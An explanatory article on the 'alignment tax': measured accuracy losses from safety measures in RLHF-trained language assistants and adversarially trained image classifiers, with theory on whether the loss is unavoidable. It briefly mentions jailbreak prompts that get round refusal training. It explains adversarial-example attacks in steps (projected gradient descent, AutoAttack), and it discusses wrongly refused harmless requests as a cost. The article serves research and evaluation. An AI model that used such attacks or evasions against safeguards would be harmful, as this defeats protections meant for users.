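# Safety measures that cost machine-learning models some of their capability: what has been measured

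## What a capability cost is, and the claim that safety is nearly free

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to identify what a picture shows. A language model learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions. An attacker can make a classifier misread a road sign, and a language model can give useful advice to someone planning a poisoning. Some of the measures developers use against such dangerous failures also make the system worse at its ordinary work. Researchers have measured this loss in image classifiers, chat assistants and commercial products, but they disagree about what the results show overall.

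Developers apply these measures at different stages of building and running a system. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with a faint pattern that no person would notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes such examples in the model's training. Refusal is a model declining to answer a request; developers train models to do it, and attackers look for wordings that get round the training. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Data filtering means leaving the chosen material out of the training data from the start. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block them, without changing the main model.

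### Measuring the cost

The capability cost of a safety measure is how much worse a system with the measure does on ordinary tasks than a matched system without it. The matched baseline is either the same model before the developer applied the measure, or a model with the same architecture and data that never had it. On any one test:

capability cost = score of the matched baseline − score of the system with the measure

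A fall from 90% to 80% is a cost of 10 percentage points. A negative result is a gain, and gains do occur.

The test has to be the same for both systems, down to the wording of the questions, because wording alone can change a score more than the safety measure does. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, found this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their safety measure was a prompt, a text placed before every conversation to show the model how a good assistant behaves. The prompt lowered scores a little on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but trivial formatting changes moved them much more.

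Test scores capture only part of the cost of a safety measure. The measure may refuse or divert harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. A standard test will miss these wrongly blocked requests unless it includes questions close to the forbidden subjects, so the model's mathematics and reading scores may stay the same even though the nurse has lost something. Safety measures can also require extra computing, in training or each time somebody uses the model. The prompt that Askell and colleagues used contained fourteen example conversations, about 4,600 words in all, which the system had to process along with whatever the user typed.

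A developer can often exchange one form of cost for another. Askell and colleagues removed the overhead of running their model with a prompt through "context distillation", which retrained the model to give the same probabilities for each next word without the prompt as it had given with it. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small loss in quality, but it shows why a cost of zero on one measure doesn't rule out a cost on another.

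### Where the phrase "alignment tax" comes from

Papers on language models usually call capability cost an alignment tax, or sometimes a safety tax. In this field, "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people want. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between "having the AI that's robustly trying to do what I want" and having one that is competent.

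Yudkowsky expected alignment to slow development significantly. His 2017 essay "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" is listed as further reading in the *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most mental work.) His tax is on development time, so it is broader than capability cost. The EA Forum entry also defines the tax broadly, as any additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on the subject, markovial and Dakara expected the tax to fall between two extremes. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, an aligned system would be useless.

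The size of the tax matters because developers compete. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano's two responses are to find ways of paying the tax, for example by persuading or coordinating developers, and to find ways of reducing it. Developers would need little persuading if safety were nearly free.

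### The evidence from assistant training, 2021 to 2023

The belief that safety is nearly free rests largely on a few studies of one procedure, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The studies date from December 2021 to 2023, and their models are small or weak compared with those of 2026.

Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each with and without the prompt. In two of the tests, versions of the models with extra training on Python code wrote short programs. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. Lambada was the exception, with about the same small loss at every size. A prompt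 is about the lightest safety measure there is, and this one contained no example of an assistant refusing anything. The team warned that its result did not mean "more intensive alignment interventions will incur no cost".

A more intensive one followed within months. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used two kinds of comparison. In one, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one, so that the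 model would learn to avoid such answers.

Bai and colleagues then compared each assistant with the raw model it came from on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Assistants with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored worse than their raw models. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter assistants scored better when they saw only the question (zero-shot) and about the same when they also saw some worked examples (few-shot), with one trivia test as the exception. Bai and colleagues wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises capability "seems to be an almost-categorical no" for large models, and they headed their summary of results with the claim that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance".

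The training improved zero-shot results but left few-shot results about the same, which suggests that it mostly taught large models to recognise what a question wanted, something a few examples would have taught them anyway. The gains were modest, as Bai and colleagues said of their programming results, where giving the raw code model a suitable prompt did slightly better than RLHF. The workers had also collected their comparisons using 52-billion-parameter models, so, as the team noted, the data may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

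A larger difficulty with the baseline is that assistant training combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and only training for harmlessness is a safety measure in the ordinary sense. The proper baseline is therefore an assistant with the same helpfulness training and no harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues trained such models, and their workers, judging helpfulness alone, preferred them to models trained for both. However, when compared with professional human writers, the models trained for both won 56% of comparisons and the purely helpful ones won 51%. The two aims also conflicted in the preference models. One trained only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at judging helpfulness, and one trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at judging harmlessness.

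Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training the preference model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion. They still concluded that the tension was real and that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin". So the paper most often used to support the "nearly free" claim also reports a measured cost of harmlessness, in a comparison that the headline claim does not use.

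Ouyang and colleagues did find losses, and they are the best documented of the period because the paper has the full scores. They started from GPT-3, a raw model with 175 billion parameters in its largest version, trained it first on answers that contractors had written (supervised training), and then applied RLHF. People liked the result: they preferred the largest assistant's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On several public tests, though, it had become worse. The repair was a change to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

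average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

Here x is a request, y the model's answer and r the preference model's score for that answer. The term with β is a penalty that grows as the model π moves away from π₀, its state after supervised training. The repair is the term with γ, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z from GPT-3's original training data, so that it keeps training on text prediction during RLHF. Plain RLHF has γ = 0.

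| Test (175-billion-parameter models) | GPT-3 | After supervised training | After plain RLHF | After RLHF with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, reading, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
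| HellaSwag, common sense, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

*Scores from Ouyang and colleagues, on scales that run to 100; higher is better.*

Plain RLHF lowered the few-shot reading score by almost 18 points, and the repair restored all of them. The repaired model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but its translation score stayed about 3 points down. On zero-shot DROP, it still scored 12 points below GPT-3, a loss of nearly half. Most of that drop happened during supervised training, before RLHF began, and the gap shrinks to about 2 points when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Most likely, the model could still do the task but had picked up a way of answering that scores poorly on the test. Whatever the cause, the 12-point loss remains for users who ask a question without giving examples.

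The repair needed the old training text. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β, the penalty on drift, to 100 times its usual value in a smaller model, but the losses remained and the preference score fell sharply. The repair doubled the length of the RLHF run, but the whole run still took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique", which is fair for what they measured.

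They mostly measured obedience. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished models generally did what a user asked even where that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, the models produced more toxic text than GPT-3. These results are good evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is taught to follow instructions, but very little evidence of how much it loses when it is taught to refuse.

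Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, later applied existing RLHF methods to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and reported a "pronounced alignment tax", or loss of capability, on language tasks. The techniques they tried for reducing this forgetting tended to weaken the alignment as well. The best compromise came from simply averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. A refinement that uses a different mix for each layer is meant to do better. These results are consistent with those of Bai and colleagues, who also found losses in models in this size range.

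The design of the reward also seems to affect how much capability a model loses. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning fell below its supervised baseline on a broad collection of language tasks, which the paper counts as a "severe" tax. The loss was smaller when the rewards differed with the type of request.

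### Which safety scores rise with capability

All these studies measure how adding safety affects a model's ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead examines how safety changes with ability, across dozens of language models. It combines each model's results on standard tests of ability into a single capability score, then checks how closely the results of each safety test follow that score.

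Many safety scores closely tracked general capability. Ratings of how well a model chats rose with capability, as did scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, did not. Safety scores for hazardous knowledge fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more about everything, including weapons. The paper's title refers to the risk that a lab presents ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

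This matters for the assistant studies because Askell, Bai and Ouyang and their colleagues all used TruthfulQA as evidence of better alignment. When a safety test mostly measures ability, safety and ability will almost automatically appear to improve together. Qualities that do not improve with ability need separate safety measures, which can reduce capability. A correlation across published models cannot show the size of that reduction, because it does not compare any model with its matched baseline.

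### Three versions of the claim

People who say that safety is nearly free may mean quite different things, and evidence that sinks one version can leave the others untouched.

For large models, studies from 2021 to 2023 mostly support the claim that training a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant reduces its capability only slightly. Evidence against the claim would be a large model that scored clearly lower after this training on general tests, both zero-shot and few-shot, even once the developer had tried the known repairs. Losses in small models are weak evidence against it, since Bai and colleagues reported them too. Later results on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are a more serious challenge. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites, in its literature survey, a finding that alignment degrades reasoning more than other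 abilities.

(b) *Any safety measure can be added with little loss of capability.* Few people defend this explicitly, but it is easy to slip into assuming it. Bai and colleagues hoped to have shown that AI systems can become "safer and more useful at the same time, and without performance costs", without limiting the claim to particular kinds of safety. Because the claim covers every measure, it would be refuted by one worthwhile protection that greatly reduces capability relative to a matched baseline, even after competent people have tried to reduce the loss. A clumsy first attempt would not be enough, nor would a low score on one test if another method gave the same protection with less loss. A proof that no method could avoid the loss would be stronger evidence than any experiment, provided that its assumptions hold for real systems.

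(c) *The cost falls as methods and models improve.* This claim is about a trend, so no single measurement can refute it, however high the cost. Testing it requires a series of measurements over time or over model size, with the level of protection held constant. If a company loosens its classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, the cost falls, but only because the classifier gives less protection.

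A cost that stopped falling as models grew would count against the trend. Young gives a theoretical reason why this might happen. Assuming that a model represents safety and each ability as directions in a space, Young argues that the cost depends on how much those directions overlap. Some of the overlap arises only because the model packs many features into limited space, and this part shrinks as the model grows, unless the number of abilities grows with it. Some arises because the tasks share something with what the safety training suppresses, and this part remains. The paper reports no new measurements, but it suggests that a laboratory could plot the cost for each task against model size to see which curves flatten out above zero.

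## Robust image classifiers compared with ordinary ones

Image classifiers have the longest record of measured capability loss from a safety measure. Since 2017 researchers have trained hundreds of them to resist adversarial examples, mostly on the same few test sets and against attackers with the same limits, so their scores are easier to compare than those of chat assistants. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated kind of attack. Capability loss here means the drop in clean accuracy.

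### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program shows the network a labelled image and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts the network's weights (its parameters) slightly so that the loss falls. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. The search finds a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, and the program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation inside another:

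min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and δ is the change to the image. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimize that maximum.

The attacker may only use small changes. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 means that no number may move by more than 8 steps up or down, about 3% of the range, although all of them may move at once. A person usually sees the same picture afterwards. Training within this limit goes as follows:

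1. Add a small random change to the image, within the limit.
2. Calculate, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step, such as 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than 8/255 from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Mądry and colleagues did seven rounds, and later work commonly does ten.
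6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

Steps 1 to 5 are called projected gradient descent. They aren't guaranteed to find the worst possible change, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that the search usually gets close to the worst an attack of this type can do.

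The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network scored 99.2% with ordinary training and 98.8% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network still got more than 89% right under the strongest attack they tried. CIFAR-10 is a harder set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat and truck. On it, the same wide network scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which is 7.9 points lower, and the adversarially trained version got only 45.8% right under a 20-round attack. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training worked on them. This is probably because a robust network has to separate whole neighbourhoods of images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary.

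The search also takes computing time, and shortening it can make training fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a single-step search. Its accuracy under a 20-round attack was 44.36% after 20 passes through the training data and 0% after 21. By then the changes the search produced were no stronger than random noise, so the network was no longer training against a real attack. A better single-step method avoided this failure and took 20 seconds per pass, compared with 133 for the ten-round search. The faster searches did not recover the lost clean accuracy, which was between 81.6% and 83.8% for all five methods compared on this network.

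### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Strictly, an image should count towards robust accuracy only if no allowed change to it can fool the model. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. Many defences have looked robust under weak attacks and later failed.

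The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes and maximise different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that will fool the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no access to the model's internal calculations. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model. The tester has no settings to adjust, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly.

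RobustBench is a public leaderboard for which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, assuming that the attacker knows everything about it. They exclude models that behave randomly, solve a fresh optimisation problem for each image, or have a loss that gives the attacker no direction to follow, since these features often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each number in the image by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and by at most 4/255 on ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs. A separate CIFAR-10 track instead limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) to 0.5. This attacker is considerably weaker, since changing every number by 8/255 would give an overall size of about 1.7.

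### 186 robust models and their baselines

Papers on robustness usually report a robust model's accuracy on clean and attacked images but not the accuracy of an ordinary model, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tracks, using several baselines. Some come from the Papers with Code leaderboards, which collect published scores: the best ordinary model, the median one, and the best up to the year the robust model appeared. The closest to a matched baseline is the published score of an ordinary model with the same architecture, which Bunzel looked up by hand in model collections and in the papers that introduced each architecture.

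| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Cost against best ordinary model | Cost against same architecture | Cost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
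| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

*From Bunzel. Accuracies in per cent, costs in percentage points; a positive cost is a loss.*

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models are often large networks of a different design. Comparing models of the same architecture shrinks the gap by about a third on the main CIFAR-10 track and by half on ImageNet. The remaining gap is still large. On CIFAR-100, the average robust model misclassifies a third of unaltered images, while an ordinary model of a typical matched architecture misclassifies about a fifth.

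The most robust models also lose accuracy on clean images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list gets 93.6% of clean images right, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and 75.28% under attack. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which starts with a network that has already had adversarial training and inserts a filter before each activation function, the step that turns a layer's sums into its outputs. The filter blocks small variations around a feature's average value, which gives an attacker less to exploit. The most robust CIFAR-100 model gets only 75.13% of clean images right and 44.78% under attack, and the most robust ImageNet model gets 78.80% and 62.12%.

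Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the weaker-attack CIFAR-10 track and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. His text also gives a third, 0.17 points ahead on the same CIFAR-10 track. The two CIFAR-10 leads are doubtful because they are measured against proxies. When Bunzel could find no published score for an architecture, he used the score of a related one, as he did for 94 of the 184 models that have an architecture baseline. The model with the 0.17-point lead is a WideResNet-70-16, a network 70 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. Its proxy is a WideResNet-40-8, which is shallower and half as wide and scores 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10, also a fairly small network, has a published score of 96.0%, so an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably beat the proxy by enough to remove the lead. The ImageNet model is compared with an ordinary network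 of the same architecture, so its lead is harder to dismiss, but it is one model in 30.

The baselines have other weaknesses. Bunzel trained no ordinary models himself and took all the scores from other people's work, which used various training recipes. He matched models by architecture but not by training data. About a quarter of the robust models on the two 8/255 tracks had extra training data, which Croce and colleagues say clearly helps both scores. These models' baselines may not have had this advantage, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger than the table shows. For ResNet-type ImageNet models, he also used baseline scores from the original training recipe instead of newer and better ones, which makes the loss look smaller too. Some of his chart captions contradict his tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the mean is 87.5%.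 The tables match the individual models' scores and are more reliable.

Differences between published models partly reflect what their developers were aiming for. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so developers who want a high place have reason to give up clean accuracy for it. Many of them train with a loss function that includes an explicit weight for balancing the two, and a different weight would change the drop in clean accuracy. The averages therefore show how much clean accuracy developers have given up in practice, but not the smallest drop possible. Whether some drop is unavoidable in principle is a theoretical question.

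### Whether the cost is falling

Bunzel's averages by year of publication can be set against the best ordinary model known at the time.

| Year | CIFAR-10: mean clean accuracy of robust models | CIFAR-10: gap to best ordinary model | ImageNet: mean clean accuracy of robust models | ImageNet: gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99 | 12.38 | 62.56 | 24.98 |
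| 2020 | 84.56 | 14.94 | 60.25 | 29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39 | 11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50 | 12.00 | 72.64 | 18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16 | 6.34 | 75.88 | 15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42 | 8.08 | 77.35 | 13.65 |

*Means from Bunzel, for the 8/255 and 4/255 tracks; the gaps are differences between his columns.*

The gap between ordinary and robust classifiers on ImageNet halved between 2020 and 2024. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 15 points to 8. The low CIFAR-10 figure for 2018 reflects a weak ordinary model more than a good robust one. The CIFAR-10 gap has narrowed partly because the best ordinary score has been 99.5% since 2020 and has almost no room to rise, so any progress by robust models reduces the gap.

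Robust classifiers have become more robust even as their loss of clean accuracy has shrunk. The Mądry network of 2017 had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. By March 2021 the top model on RobustBench had 92.23% and 66.56%, and the best models of 2024 are near 93.6% and 75%. The 2017 robust accuracy was measured with a milder attack than AutoAttack, so the real gain in robustness is larger than the difference between these figures. This is good evidence, at least on CIFAR-10, for the version of the "nearly free" claim in which the accuracy loss shrinks as methods improve.

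Much of the gain came from more data. The 2021 leader had extra images, while the best model of that time without them had 88.50% clean and 64.58% robust accuracy, even with synthetic training images made by another model. The use of synthetic images then grew. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best network on 500 million images, seven synthetic ones for every real one, and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A network they trained on synthetic images alone reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

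It is hard to say how this affects the capability loss, because nobody in these comparisons trained an ordinary network of the same size on the same 500 million images. The loss is about 2 points compared with ordinary networks of this family, which score 95% to 96% with standard training, and about 6 points compared with the best ordinary model. The true figure is probably between the two.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that an adversarial training step with a ten-round search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Training their best models to sort tiny images into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Developers have in effect reduced the loss in accuracy by using more computation in training.

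How far could they take the swap? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of up to 100 million images and of varying quality, and fitted

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are constants. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. B and E both fall as the synthetic images become more realistic.

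The formula showed that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the data it had. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images for the same total computing, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, which is hundreds of millions of times what the paper's best model used. The details of an extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude deserve little trust, but the conclusion that computing alone won't solve the problem soon doesn't depend on them.

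Flaws in the test may explain the 90% ceiling and some of the missing robust accuracy. Three members of the team, along with the language model GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the attack had left no clear object of the right class or had created a convincing object of the wrong class. If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy under attack would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This evidence is limited because the human labellers were only three people from the same team, and the attacks targeted the network, not people.

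The forecast covers robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy. In the three networks for which Bartoldson and colleagues give both scores, clean accuracy rose with more computing from 93.11% to 93.27% to 93.68%, while robust accuracy rose from 71.59% to 71.7% to 73.71%.

Evidence on the trend after 2024 is thin. Bunzel's yearly figures stop there because the newest model on RobustBench when he made his comparison dated from that year. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still describe the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as "persistent". They aimed to save memory rather than set a record, and their starting point, ordinary adversarial training, gave a transformer 85.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.60% under a 20-round attack, far below the best of 2024. They found that about 5% of the parameters receive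 most of the adversarial training signal, and that training only those gives roughly the same robustness as training all of them. When they set those parameters to zero in a finished network, robust accuracy fell to 3.70% and clean accuracy to 29.82%. In this network at least, robustness and ordinary recognition depend on many of the same weights, which is the kind of overlap that Young expects to produce a trade-off.

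### Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one

A developer who already has an accurate ordinary classifier can keep it and add a robust one beside it. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS* (a different Bai from the one who led the assistant study), average the probabilities that the two networks give to each label:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust, with α between ½ and 1

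The averaging works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, whereas an ordinary network under attack is often confidently wrong. Bai, Zhou and colleagues have the ordinary network put all its probability on one label. The robust network can change that answer only if its top label leads by more than (1 − α)/α. With α at 0.6, for example, it needs a lead of 67 percentage points. On a clean image where the robust network has low confidence, the combined system uses the ordinary network's answer. Under attack, the robust network usually has a big enough lead when it is right, so the system uses its answer. A simple formula with three adjustable constants widens the difference in confidence further, and neither network needs new training.

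On CIFAR-100, where robustness reduces clean accuracy most, the combination gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. A combination of this type also has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model on Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 track, at 4.27 points. These large gains for very little lost protection show that a good part of the accuracy loss in published models was avoidable. However, the user has to run two networks on every image. The ordinary network's all-or-nothing vote also blocks the gradients that standard attacks follow, and RobustBench's organisers are suspicious of such obstacles. Bai, Zhou and colleagues built stronger attacks to get round it, so the robust scores depend partly on how well they attacked their own system.

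### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can make classifiers better at ordinary images, as Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed on ImageNet in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because clean and attacked images have different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal using the average and spread of the current batch of images, and a mixed batch gives figures that suit neither kind. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network one set of these layers for clean images and another for attacked images, while all the other weights serve both. After training, the developer discards the set for attacked images.

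AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Smaller EfficientNets gained less, at most 0.4 points for those below the B4 size. Four older ResNet networks gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points with AdvProp, whereas mixing clean and attacked images in the usual way lowered their accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.2 points. Xie and colleagues found that the usual mixing improved EfficientNet-B7 by 0.6 points. They attributed this to the larger network and to milder attacks, limited to 4/255 rather than the 16/255 allowed in earlier papers. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) re-implemented AdvProp on ResNet-50 and reports a gain of 0.8 points, but it shares authors with the original paper, so it is not an independent check.

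These gains are real, but they don't show that a network can resist attacks without losing accuracy. In AdvProp, the attacked images serve as extra training data that keeps the network from overfitting, and half of the training still uses clean images. Xie and colleagues found that the networks improved on blurred and noisy photographs, naturally difficult ones and ones with altered textures, but none of these tests involved an attacker searching for the most damaging change to each image. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also distinguishes AdvProp, which aims at clean accuracy, from adversarial training, which generally sacrifices some of that accuracy for robustness.

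Xie and colleagues ran the finished EfficientNet-B7 on clean images using the normalisation layers that AdvProp reserves for attacked images and normally discards. Accuracy fell to 83.3%, 1.2 points below the same network without adversarial training. This suggests that the accuracy lost to adversarial training is linked to those layers.

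## Whether theory says the loss is unavoidable

Robust image classifiers have become more accurate on clean images over the years, but they are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Theorists have studied whether this gap can be closed, using tasks simple enough to solve exactly. In some of these tasks no method can avoid the loss of accuracy, and in others the loss disappears with enough data. The result depends on what the theorist assumes about the data and the attacker.

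### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The classifier has to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, from a list of numbers called features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y the rest of the time.
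- Each of d weak features is random noise with an average of η·y and a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

If η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging many weak features cancels most of the noise. With 10,000 of them, the average has mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier can therefore be almost perfect without using the strong feature.

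An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can't disguise the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. But moving each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label changes their average to −0.03·y, which is what the other class would produce. The averaging classifier is then almost always wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

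Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict binds every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) · δ

When p is 95%, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues give the same two figures.

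Counting cases shows where the 19% comes from. Take 1,000 inputs, of which 50 have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it gets at least 40 of those 50 right, and it can only do that by following the weak features against the strong one. Then the attacker flips the weak features of the other 950 inputs. Each of them now has a strong feature pointing one way and weak features pointing the other, just like the 50, and the classifier has no way to tell them apart. It follows the weak features in at least 80% of these cases and gets 760 wrong. It also fails on the original 50, where both kinds of feature now point to the wrong label. That leaves 190 right out of 1,000. (If some of the 10 clean mistakes fall outside the 50, the total is lower still.)

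More data can't remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because the task itself creates it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training on unlimited data gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives p for both, which is 95% in this example, so it lowers clean accuracy by at least 4 points.

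It is harder to say whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to features only weakly connected to the label, while the robust one gave none to features whose connection fell below a threshold. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more and more of the weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This fits the theory, but linear classifiers of digits are very different from deep networks that recognise animals.

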